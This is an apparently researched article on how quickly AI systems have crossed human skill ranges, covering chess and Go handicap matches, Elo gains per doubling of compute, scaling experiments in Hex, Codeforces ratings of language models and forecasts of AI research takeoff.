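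In fast games the lead is much larger. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on the ideas behind AlphaZero, and its developers have tuned versions of it to play without a particular piece, as The Spectator explains in a chess column. Hikaru Nakamura played three matches against these versions:

- With a knight missing, at three minutes a game plus two seconds a move, Nakamura scored 2 points out of 16, according to Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*. Other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games without winning once.
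- With a rook missing, at the same speed, Nakamura lost 4½ to 9½, and was surprised to lose at all. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, notes that the program was running on better hardware by then.
- With the queen missing, in even faster bullet games, the match was a draw.

The scores show that an extra handicap can make little difference at this speed. A score of 14–2 corresponds to a lead of about 340 rating points, and 9½–4½ to about 130. Giving up a rook instead of a knight, usually counted as two more pawns, therefore reduced the program's lead by only about 210 points, although better hardware may have hidden part of the effect. Alexander reports an AI model's opinion that no program could ever win after giving up a queen, and that perfect play would level off at three to five pawns above grandmasters. Nakamura's drawn match suggests that this is wrong for bullet chess,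 though it may be right for slower games.

More thinking time helps the human. *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, a forum thread from late 2024, reports that nobody had yet managed an even score against Leela playing without a knight, but that one anonymous grandmaster had lost only 4½ to 5½ in games of 20 minutes each plus five seconds a move. In November 2025, 19 strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem for games of 90 minutes each, with prize money for wins and draws. Most of them started a rook ahead. Masters had been expected for decades to win from there, but Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) concludes that this is no longer guaranteed. The 2.4-pawn figure is therefore unlikely to apply to every opponent and time limit, and is best read as an estimate for the very best humans in serious games.

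Leela's developers keep raising the handicap. In March 2026, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) offered $300 to the first titled player with a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 to come out ahead over 30 games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. The next challenge was for Leela to play without either knight.

### Two stones in Go

Go players can measure programs' lead over humans in handicap stones. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match in Seoul against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. Shin received two stones and far more time than KataGo, with the aim of making their chances roughly equal, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). He had five hours a game. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*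 (2026).

Shin lost the first game badly, won the second by 4½ points and won the third by 11½. KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals, and many in the Go world thought even one win would be a success, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Two stones gave Shin a head start of about 18 points and, by the computer's estimate, a 99% chance of winning. That estimate assumes equally strong players, which is why Shin could still lose the first game.

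The European rating formula turns the result into a rough lead. It counts two stones as 150 points. If the best professional stands at 3000 points, and two stones make the match about even, KataGo stood at about 3150 under these time limits. On equal terms the formula then gives odds of

((3300 − 3000) / (3300 − 3150))^7 = 2^7 = 128 to 1

in KataGo's favour, which is about 840 Elo-type points. That is a little more than the lead of the best chess programs over Carlsen. However, three games are a small sample, the formula is very sensitive this close to its ceiling, and KataGo would have been stronger with more time.

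Estimates put perfect play at the same ceiling of 3300 points, which leaves KataGo a stone and a half of room to improve. Old guesses by professionals are similar. A participant in the forum thread *Code Name* (2026) recalls a saying, probably by the twentieth-century player Go Seigen, that a game against God would be uncertain with a two-stone handicap and almost surely won with three.

A program can be stronger than every human and still have weaknesses that its rating against ordinary opponents doesn't show. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) cites researchers who trained programs solely to exploit particular weaknesses in KataGo. These programs won more than 97% of their games against it, even when KataGo calculated some moves ahead.

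## How much rating does more computing power buy?

The pace at which chess programs crossed the human range is the product of two numbers:

points per year = points per doubling of effective compute × doublings per year

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. A computer that runs twice as fast counts as one doubling, and so does a new algorithm that plays equally well with half the computation.

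By AI Impacts' figures, chess programs gained 2,082 points in 49 years, or about 42 a year. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) gives figures for computing power alone, covering programs from Bernstein's in 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. The computing power they used grew by 38% a year, doubling every 26 months. Each tenfold increase went with a gain of 242 points, or 73 per doubling. A gain of 73 points every 26 months is 34 a year, close to the 37.6 that these programs actually gained. At 73 points per doubling, crossing the human range takes about 29 doublings, a 400-million-fold increase in computing power.

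The ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line, by about 37 points a year, from MacHack at about 1500 in the mid-1960s to Deep Rybka 3 at about 3200 in 2011. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) explains this steady gain by the way the programs search. Each extra half-move of lookahead multiplies the number of positions a program must examine by a roughly constant factor. Computers also get faster by a constant factor every few years, so programs can search one half-move deeper at regular intervals.

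In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, had copies of it play each other at different search depths. The copy that looked four half-moves ahead scored 16 out of 20 against the one that looked three ahead, a rating lead of about 240 points. Chess programmers of the time estimated that searching half a move deeper added 250 points and required examining about 5.5 times as many positions, which comes to roughly 100 points per doubling of positions. Thompson found that the gain from searching deeper shrank above a rating of about 2000. The Deep Blue team later planned its hardware assuming that a tenfold increase in speed would add 200 points, or 60 per doubling.

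### Why the gain shrinks

The figure of 73 points per doubling mixes two causes, because later programs had better algorithms as well as faster computers. Playing an engine against a slowed-down copy of itself isolates the effect of computing power. Here are results for Houdini 3, an engine from 2013:

| Positions examined per move, slower copy and faster copy | Faster copy's lead |
|---|---|
| 2,000 and 4,000 | 303 |
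| 8,000 and 16,000 | 237 |
| 32,000 and 64,000 | 179 |
| 128,000 and 256,000 | 136 |
| 512,000 and 1 million | 115 |
| 2 million and 4 million | 79 |

Each doubling of computing power adds less rating than the one before. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* reports this pattern in more than 110,000 games between versions of two modern engines, with the gain shrinking until the curve is almost flat. Only a few hundred of those games were at the highest setting, so the flat end is less certain. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, needed to search fewer than 1,000 positions a move to beat a good club player, and fewer than 100,000 to beat a player of top human strength.

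The forum discussion *SMP SF Formula* quotes a test from before Stockfish used neural networks. Running on eight processor threads, Stockfish scored 476 wins, 521 draws and 3 losses against itself on one thread, a lead of 179 rating points, or 60 per doubling of threads. Threads searching in parallel waste some of their work, and if eight threads do only about six times the useful work of one, as one participant expected, the gain is nearer 70 points per doubling of useful computing power.

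Draws probably explain part of the flattening. If perfect play leads to a draw, an engine that almost never makes a losing mistake will almost always draw, even against a perfect opponent, so extra computing power cannot give any opponent a much higher rating.

The usual rule of thumb, about 70 points per doubling of computing power, describes strong engines at ordinary speeds but is too low for a modern engine rated within the human range. Houdini's rating rose from about 1280 to about 2780 in eight doublings. At the historical rate of 73 points per doubling, the same climb would have taken more than 20 doublings. Games between copies of one engine exaggerate rating gaps, perhaps by as much as two thirds, but that explains only part of the difference. Better algorithms also changed how much rating an engine gained from each doubling.

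### Hardware or algorithms?

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a post on LessWrong, tries to separate the contributions of hardware and software to recent progress by comparing Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home computer of 2021 ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as one of 2013. With eight times the computing power, Stockfish 3 closed 189 points of the gap to Stockfish 13, or 63 points per doubling.

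That gap is 379 points on a public list that compares many engines and 631 points in Stockfish's own tests, which play one version against another. According to the post, hardware accounts for 30 to 50% of the progress and algorithms for the rest.

This probably overstates hardware's share. Both gaps appear to be between the two versions at similar computing power, so they measure only the gain from better algorithms, and the gain from hardware has to be added. The total gain over the eight years would then be 568 points by the public list, a third of it from hardware, or 820 points by Stockfish's own tests, less than a quarter of it from hardware.

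The same post also reports that Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the computing power to play as well as Stockfish 13, so better algorithms were worth five doublings. Faster computers added three more, for a total of eight doublings of effective computing power in eight years. The games had at most 30 seconds on the clock, and the author only assumes that the result holds for slower ones.

In earlier experiments, the same author slowed down Stockfish 8, from 2016. At modern speeds, halving its thinking time lowered its rating by only 14 points, though the sample was just 100 games. The author estimated that Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov on a 100-megahertz home computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue did so on a supercomputer. With the right algorithm, chess programs could have surpassed the human range on much weaker machines than they did.

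One test ran Rebel 6, a 1990s engine, on modern hardware against Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the rating gap was too large to measure and the result sets only a lower limit.

### Jones's experiments with Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) isolates the effect of computing power by varying it while keeping everything else fixed. It uses Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Hex can be played on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the difficulty of the game as well as the amount of computation.

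Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero's method of self-play, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single artificial neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play one another, 1,024 games per pair and about 700 million games in all. To anchor the top of the rating scale, he matched the best snapshots against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Training took about 500 hours in total on a single consumer graphics card.

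On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training stayed at the level of random play until training passed some minimum, then rose linearly with the logarithm of compute until it levelled off at perfect play. During the rise, each tenfold increase in training added about 500 points, or 150 per doubling, whatever the size of the board.

Each step up in board size, for example from 7×7 to 8×8, multiplied the training computation needed for perfect play by seven, and the computation needed to improve on random play at all by four. The gap between random and perfect play also grew. Curves fitted to the small boards predicted the results on the large ones well, which is useful because small experiments take little computation.

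Jones's simpler version of the slope is that a player with twice the compute wins about two thirds of the time. The measured slope is slightly steeper, since winning two thirds of the time corresponds to a lead of 120 points. The same fraction holds in a toy game where each player draws as many random numbers as they have compute, and the highest number wins. If Anna draws 20 numbers and Ben draws 10, each of the 30 is equally likely to be the highest, so Anna wins two times out of three. Hex players may in effect be drawing strategies from a pool in this way, but Jones calls the match a coincidence until somebody finds it in other games.

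A program can also spend computing power during a game, by searching further ahead before each move. On the 9×9 board, a program given ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well, until it was hardly searching at all. Jones had expected search to take much less computing power than training, and explains the result by noting that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. A forecast based on training compute alone will therefore miss some ways to make a program stronger.

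Later work found similar lines in other games. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros saw Elo rise with the logarithm of training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, and with the size of the network too. They restated the result in terms of playing strength, a number γ for each player defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them. Since γ is proportional to 10^(R/400), where R is the Elo rating, a straight line in Elo becomes a power law:

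γ ∝ C^a, where C is compute and a = (points per tenfold increase) / 400

For Jones's Hex programs, a is 1.25, so a tenfold increase in training multiplies the odds by about 18. For the historical chess programs, a is about 0.6, so a tenfold increase multiplies the odds by about 4.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that this growth soon stops mattering in games against people. Chess engines might keep getting stronger over many more tenfold increases in computing power, but a modest amount is already enough to beat every human.

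### Go before and after AlphaGo

Go programs improved slowly for decades and then very fast. The slow rate can only be estimated roughly, because early programs rarely had ratings. If programs reached beginner level in 1987, the latest likely date, and were just below a new professional in September 2015, they gained about 2,370 Elo-type points in 28 years by the European rating formula, or 85 a year. The true figure is probably lower, because programs may have reached beginner level earlier or been weaker in 2015. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, six months later, and the gap between a new professional and the very best players is about 840 points.

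Faster computers can't explain a jump of that size in six months. DeepMind had a better way of turning computation into strength, and probably used far more computation than earlier Go programmers.

According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), the neural network in AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, played well alone but far better with search. AlphaGo Zero's strength also rose more steeply with thinking time than that of conventional engines. During training, it improved in short bursts followed by plateaus, whereas Jones's Hex programs improved smoothly.

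In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Redwood Research, June 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated one of those bursts from AlphaGo Zero's published training curve. Between hours 15 and 40 of the run, the program's rating rose from about 2400, roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human, to about 4000, somewhat above the best human. It gained about 1,600 points while its total training time grew less than threefold. That is more than 1,100 points per doubling, about seven times Jones's slope.

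The comparison is too favorable to AlphaGo Zero. Programs often improve sharply late in training because developers shrink the adjustments to the network on a schedule, and a small network learns quickly at first but levels off early. The final AlphaGo Zero had a larger network and apparently needed more computation to reach both 2400 and 4000. Greenblatt also suspects, without firm data, that the original AlphaGo crossed the human range much more slowly.

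### One standard deviation for ten times the compute

Elo ratings can't measure skill in professions where people don't play against each other. To estimate how far AI might improve once it matched the best human researchers, Greenblatt instead measured ability in standard deviations among the people in a profession. He estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute raises an AI's ability by about 1.2 standard deviations, while also allowing three times as many copies to run, each 1.25 times as fast. He describes the 1.2 as a bit above 1 "with huge error bars".

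The estimate rests mainly on exam results. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5, its predecessor at OpenAI, by these margins:

- 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, a US university entrance test
- 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE, a test for graduate school, and 1.4 on the verbal part
- 1.2 on the LSAT, for law school
- 1.9 on a school calculus exam

The average is 1.2 standard deviations. Greenblatt puts the difference in effective compute at 10 to 30 times, so that is 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. OpenAI's later reasoning models improved by about one standard deviation in competition mathematics and programming at each step, with perhaps ten times the compute.

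Two other comparisons give larger numbers. AlphaGo Zero rose from the level of the 1,000th-best player to that of the best with less than a threefold increase in training. That rise is about 1.9 standard deviations if the field has between 100,000 and a million players, which would make about four standard deviations per tenfold increase. Greenblatt widens this to two to four, or nearer one if the program is not allowed to search during play. The second comparison is with human brains. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average, about 12% by volume, score on average 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in volume is about 20 such steps, which would correspond to six standard deviations of IQ. Larger AI models are also trained on more data, and adjusting for that cuts the figure to about three. Greenblatt gives the brain comparison little weight,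 since larger brains may go with better health or fewer harmful mutations, but it raises his estimate somewhat.

Chess ratings offer a check on Greenblatt's estimate that doesn't depend on exams. The standard deviation of FIDE's list is about 280 points, so the historical gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power is about 0.9 standard deviations. The gain per tenfold increase in effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, would be smaller. Houdini 3 gained about 620 points, or 2.2 standard deviations, per tenfold increase in computing power as it climbed from 1280 to 2780, though this figure isn't corrected for the inflation in games between copies of the program. The slope is therefore below Greenblatt's estimate for the history of the field and well above it for a single good program.

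Greenblatt compares the standard-deviation rule with one based on rank. Under the rank rule, each tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's place among professionals 20-fold, for example from 1,000th to 50th. An AI that is already the best becomes as good as the best person in a world with 20 times as many people. He intends the rule only for AIs in about the top quarter of a profession.

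The two rules agree for an AI about 1.5 standard deviations above the median, where gaining another 1.2 standard deviations also improves its rank about 20-fold. They diverge further up because, on a bell curve, each additional standard deviation passes a larger share of the people still ahead. In a profession of two million people, one standard deviation above the median is about rank 300,000, two is 50,000, three is 2,700 and four is 63. Moving from the median to one standard deviation above it passes two thirds of the people ahead, while moving from three to four passes 98%.

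Greenblatt suspects that the standard-deviation rule predicts progress that is too fast near the top of the human range, given how long AI has taken to get through it, and that the rank rule predicts progress that is too slow beyond it. He illustrates the second point with Go. He thinks the best Go program anyone could build today might use 1,000 to 100 million times the effective compute of the first one to beat the best human, and that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. With 1,000 times the compute, the rank rule predicts a program only as good as the best player from 8,000 Earths, which is far too weak. With 100 million times, it predicts one as good as the best player from about 26 billion Earths, which is strong enough. The example therefore counts against the rank rule only if the lead in compute is fairly small.

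The choice of rule matters a great deal when the increase in compute is larger. Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would grow a million-fold in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. Under the standard-deviation rule, that growth adds 7.2 standard deviations, which would take an AI from just below the best humans to about six standard deviations above them. The best person in a profession of two million is only about five standard deviations above the median.

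### The slope for research skill

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, applies the same method to "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Its model starts from the human range. *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP interview with one of the group's members, explains that this range comes mostly from asking people how much better the best researcher at an AI company is than the median one. In the model's December 2025 version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, got 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. Each standard deviation therefore multiplied the value of an experiment by about 1.5.

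The second input is the speed at which AI moves through that range. Nobody had measured this for research taste, so Lifland looked at how quickly AI had crossed the human range on various other metrics and combined the results into a slope of 2.1. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, chose a slope of 3.0 and gave a much shorter justification.

The slope matters because of a feedback loop, which Lifland describes with two numbers. M is how many factors of ten research effort grows by when AI software becomes ten times as efficient and AI research taste improves as a result. β is how many factors of ten accumulated research must grow by to make software ten times as efficient. If M is greater than β, each improvement arrives sooner than the last, even without more computers or better coding. The group estimates β from the history of AI progress since the early 2010s.

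Lifland's median settings imply M = 0.248 and β = 0.315, according to a footnote in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). With these values, each doubling of research speed would take about 1.2 times as long as the one before (2^(0.315/0.248 − 1)), so the loop would slow down. The inputs are so uncertain, though, that the loop still speeds up in 38% of the model's simulations.

An M of 0.248 means that tenfold better software multiplies the value of an experiment by 1.77, a gain of about 1.35 standard deviations. That is close to Greenblatt's 1.2, but the two estimates aren't independent, because Lifland commented on Greenblatt's essay before it was published. The 1.35 figure also suggests that the slope of 2.1 is the number of standard deviations gained over something larger than a tenfold increase, perhaps a typical year of progress.

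If 2.1 corresponds to 1.35 standard deviations per tenfold increase, Kokotajlo's 3.0 corresponds to about 1.9. That raises M to 0.354, above β, so each doubling of research speed would take about 7% less time than the one before. The effect is smaller but still large in the group's full model, which also includes growth in computing power. According to a comment by Lifland on the AI Futures Project's blog, changing only the slope in Kokotajlo's settings to 2.1 lengthens the time between an AI that can replace a company's programmers and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

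Lifland later saw early results from a test of AI research taste and raised his slope to 2.3 and his figure for the best researcher's advantage from 3.7 to 4. The same arithmetic then gives an M of about 0.29, which is still below β if β hasn't changed.

In the model, each standard deviation of taste is worth about the same within the human range, but less further up because taste has a limit. A survey of 12 people gives some support for the constant rate within the human range, since the gain per standard deviation was about the same from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extended the constant rate to an AI nine standard deviations above the median, but had no idea whether its research ideas would be 50 times as good, as that rate implies.

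With these values, the loop speeds up when AI gains more than about 1.7 standard deviations of taste per tenfold increase in effective compute. Results from games fall on both sides of that threshold. Chess programs gained 0.9 or less over their history, Houdini gained up to 2.2, and AlphaGo Zero gained two to four.

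## How fast have language models climbed human rating scales?

Codeforces, a programming-contest site, rates its contestants much as FIDE rates chess players. In March 2023 GPT-4, then the strongest general-purpose language model, rated below 95% of them. In July 2026 an OpenAI system beat twelve of the world's best competitive programmers in a live final. Chess programs took 49 years to make a comparable climb. Language models are still mediocre at chess, so a fast climb on one human scale doesn't imply a fast climb on another.

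### The spread of people on Codeforces

Everyone in a Codeforces contest gets the same programming problems. A contestant's place depends on which problems they solve, how quickly, and how many wrong attempts they make first. Ratings use Elo's curve and count finishing ahead of another contestant as a win.

123gjweq2 (2024) calculated percentiles for 89,352 people who had competed in the previous six months and entered at least six contests, in *2024 Codeforces Rating Distribution + rating percentiles*. The two highest ratings below come from the site's top-ten lists. One list, from 2026, appears beside the post *Codeforces rating distribution*, and an older one appears beside *2023 Codeforces Rating Distribution*.

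| Rating | Position |
|---|---|
| 4009 | First on the older list (tourist) |
| 3792 | First on the 2026 list (Benq) |
| 3000 | 99.93rd percentile |
| 2400 | 99.2nd percentile |
| 1900 | 94th percentile |
| 1143 | Median |

On Codeforces, Benq is rated 2,649 points above the median contestant, or about seven standard deviations of the ratings there. Carlsen is about 1,090 points above the median player on FIDE's list, or about four standard deviations of that list. A bell curve with the Codeforces standard deviation of 378 would put nobody above 3000, but about 60 people were rated above that. Some of the width may come from the format, since a contest with many problems works like a long match, and long matches spread ratings out.

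### Rating a program that never entered

AI companies usually test a model on old contests and work out where it would have finished. They then look for the rating r that fits the model's place m:

m = the sum, over all human contestants i, of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400))

Each term is the chance that contestant i finishes ahead of a player rated r. If 1,000 people, all rated 1500, enter a contest and the model comes 91st, the formula gives it a rating of 1900. If it comes first, it gets 2700, the highest rating possible in that contest. A model's rating therefore depends partly on how many people it faced and how good they were.

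A model's rating also depends on the conditions of the test. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used twelve contests from December 2023 to August 2024, all later than the models' training data. Each model could submit ten solutions per problem, as DeepMind's earlier system AlphaCode could, and any correct one counted. This was a little generous to the models, because human contestants see only preliminary test results during a contest. A model can also work on every problem at once, so OpenAI adjusted for speed by giving its model o3, for each problem it solved, the median score of the people who had solved that problem after the same number of failures.

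The earlier and later ratings come from different tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the first two in the table, and OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) gives the next three. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports a single attempt at 222 problems, excluding easy ones, from contests held between April and October 2025. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used contests from January to July 2025. *Solvita* (2026) placed its models in the official standings of past contests and describes the result as an estimate, not an official account rating.

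| Published | Model | Estimated rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 260 | *GPT-4 Technical Report* |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 392 | *GPT-4 Technical Report* |
| September 2024 | GPT-4o | 808 | OpenAI |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 1258 | OpenAI |
| September 2024 | o1 | 1673 | OpenAI |
| February 2025 | o1-ioi, trained further on programming | 2214 | *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* |
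| February 2025 | o3, early version | 2724 | *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 3455 | Google DeepMind |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 2590 | *Nemotron-Cascade 2* |
| May 2026 | Three models working alone | 2700 to 2850 | *Solvita* |
| May 2026 | The same models in an agent loop | above 3000 | *Solvita* |

Most of the rise in 2024 came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Programming suits this method because a computer can check each solution. Choosing among a model's solutions can also raise its rating. On its own, o1-ioi rated 1807. Discarding solutions that failed the public tests raised that to 2092, and a fuller method of choosing among many candidates raised it to 2214.

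### How far off could these ratings be?

GPT-5.2 came out a year after o3 was announced, but its rating is 134 points lower than o3's. It is 865 points below Gemini 3 Deep Think, which came out only about two months after GPT-5.2. Differences between the tests probably explain much of these gaps.

In *When Elo Lies* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues measured how much such differences matter. They took up the problem after one report rated DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at 2029 and a later report rated the same version at 1530. They tested five models on Codeforces contests from 2025, varying one condition at a time.

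The choice of contest affected ratings most. Codeforces sorts contests into four divisions, with the strongest contestants in Division 1. DeepSeek v3.1 had a rating of 2070 in Division 2 but 948 in Division 4. Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M2 both had a rating of 1500.5 in Division 4, although they were more than 300 points apart in Division 1. Their identical ratings look like an effect of the ceiling in the formula, because when a model solves every problem in an easy contest, its rating can't reflect how much better it is than the people it beat.

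The order in which a model submits its attempts changed its rating by up to 394 points, because Codeforces penalises wrong answers given before a correct one. Ratings also varied between runs of the same test. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,832 in one run and 1,503 in the next. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, a difference of 1,348 points.

The best reported rating for a language model rose by 3,063 points in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Deep Think, or about 1,050 a year. At that rate, an error of 500 points, which would be enormous for a human player, moves the date when models crossed a given rating by only about six months. Chess programs gained about 42 points a year, so the same error would move their dates by about twelve years.

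A single rating also describes a model less well than it describes a person. OpenAI had o3 attempt each problem 1,162 times. The model got 690 attempts right on a problem rated 2900, which few people can solve, but only 9 on one rated 1700. OpenAI estimated that o3 would be among the top 200 active contestants, but the model did not reach the solve rate of the best humans, who solved more than 85% of the problems they faced.

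### Contests in real time

Live contests avoid most of these problems because the model and the people get the same new tasks at the same time. In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals, the main programming contest for university teams. The best human team solved 11, and Google DeepMind's entry solved 10. According to Willison (2025), GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems and an experimental OpenAI model solved the hardest one.

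The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo bring together twelve of the strongest individual programmers. In the heuristic division, contestants look for the best solution they can find to an open-ended task, and in the algorithm division they solve mathematical problems exactly. In 2025 an OpenAI model led most of the ten-hour heuristic contest before the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly overtook it. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to compete in the algorithm division.

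A year later the organisers chose a heuristic task meant to suit humans, and OpenAI's system won easily. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. In the algorithm division the system solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that no human finalist solved. AtCoder had offered 600,000 yen to anyone who beat the AI and finished first (*World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*, 2026). OpenAI sponsored the event, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

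The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school pupils, gives a second measurement of the climb. At the 2024 Olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, placing it at the 49th percentile. It generated 10,000 candidate solutions per problem and submitted 50 of them, the limit for human contestants. In 2026 a system based on the Nemotron models scored 535.4 under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, compared with 498.27 for the best pupil and 361.12 needed for a gold medal (Ginsburg, 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*).

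### From the median contestant to the best

GPT-4o was below the Codeforces median of 1143 and o1-preview was above it, so OpenAI's general-purpose models had passed the median contestant by September 2024. If AI passed the best humans at the AtCoder final of July 2026, it took 22 months to go from median to champion. Based on the Olympiad, it took two years. In chess, computers took about 33 years to go from the level of the rule-of-thumb average player in 1973 to the human record in 2006.

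In February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think's rating of 3455 would have placed it seventh on the year's human top-ten list, 337 points behind Benq, so the live contests are better evidence for the end date than any estimated rating.

The start date is more debatable. DeepMind built AlphaCode specifically for programming contests, and in February 2022 it ranked close to the median contestant. Its successor, AlphaCode 2, reached the 85th percentile in December 2023. Both generated up to a million candidate solutions per problem. If the count starts with AlphaCode, the climb from median to best took almost four and a half years, and crossing the whole human range, from beginner to best, took longer. Even so, the crossing was several times faster than in chess, Go or draughts, although the range is wider in rating points.

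### The same models at chess

A general language model plays chess by writing its next move as text. Testers estimate its rating from games against chess engines set to known strengths, or against other models. The model can write an illegal move, so testers also have to decide whether that loses the game or the model may try again.

In September 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct play the chess engine Stockfish at reduced strength. He estimated the model's rating at about 1750, though it made illegal moves in 16% of its games. The chat versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse. Forfeiting 16% of games lowers a rating by only about 56 points, because a player who would otherwise score 50% against an equal opponent scores 42%.

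In the second half of 2026 the strongest language models were rated about 1500 on a public chess leaderboard. That is lower than an earlier estimate, but the two come from different tests, so they don't show that models got worse. They do suggest that models didn't climb in chess as they did on Codeforces, where the best reported rating rose by more than 3,000 points. If 1500 is roughly right on FIDE's scale, the best models are slightly below the median active FIDE player and about 1,300 points below Carlsen, but well above the median adult.

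The most likely reason for the difference is training effort. Companies have trained models intensively on programming, which customers pay for, and have little commercial reason to do the same for chess when a free engine beats every human player. A chess game can be checked as easily as a program, so nothing obvious prevents models from making a similar climb at chess. If this explanation is right, the slow progress at chess is due more to what developers have chosen to work on than to the width of human chess skill.

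### People on an index of benchmarks

Most abilities have no contests or rating pools. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one scale. A single benchmark is informative only for a while, because weak models all score near 0% and strong ones all score near 100%. Combining easy and hard benchmarks gives a longer scale, much as chains of intermediate opponents connect a beginner to Carlsen.

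Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. A model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores rise with capability. This is Elo's curve with a benchmark in place of the opponent. Epoch AI compares it to chess puzzles, which can have Elo ratings too. With α equal to 1, one unit of capability corresponds to 174 Elo points. Each benchmark has its own α, however, so a unit doesn't stand for fixed odds as an Elo point does. The zero is arbitrary here as well.

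Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. GPT-4 was at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The method assumes that one number can describe a model, but Ho and colleagues found exceptions. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, a 2026 study by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, added people by treating each group of humans as another model. It took their scores from published papers.

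| Human group | Capability | When the best models passed it | Evidence for the group's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 | Crowd workers on knowledge and science tests |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 | Four scores, one from a single doctoral student |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 | Three scores, two of them on the same test |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) | Two scores |

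On this scale, the domain expert is exactly halfway between the average human and the top performer, and AI is projected to cover each half in 29 months. Covering the whole range would take just under five years, close to Yudkowsky's figure for general-purpose AI.

The human levels are much less certain than the models' scores. The top performer's level is based on two results, one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad who scored 90% on the hardest part of a mathematics test, and one from the best player of a game about guessing where a photograph was taken, who also scored 90%. At scores that high, a small difference in score implies a large difference in capability. On a benchmark with α equal to 1, a score of 95% would imply a capability 0.75 units higher than 90% does, or about eleven months of progress at the rate in the Lab's data. The Lab gives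 a range of May 2027 to March 2028 for the projected crossing, but that range leaves out the uncertainty about the top performer's level.

The choice of benchmarks matters just as much. The Lab removed eight that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as tests of common sense. With those included, the average human ranked above the domain experts, because researchers had mostly given crowd workers the common-sense tests and experts the hard scientific ones. A reader objected that average people are still employable, so AI can't simply have passed them. The Lab replied that its claim covers only closed technical and scientific tasks done in limited time.

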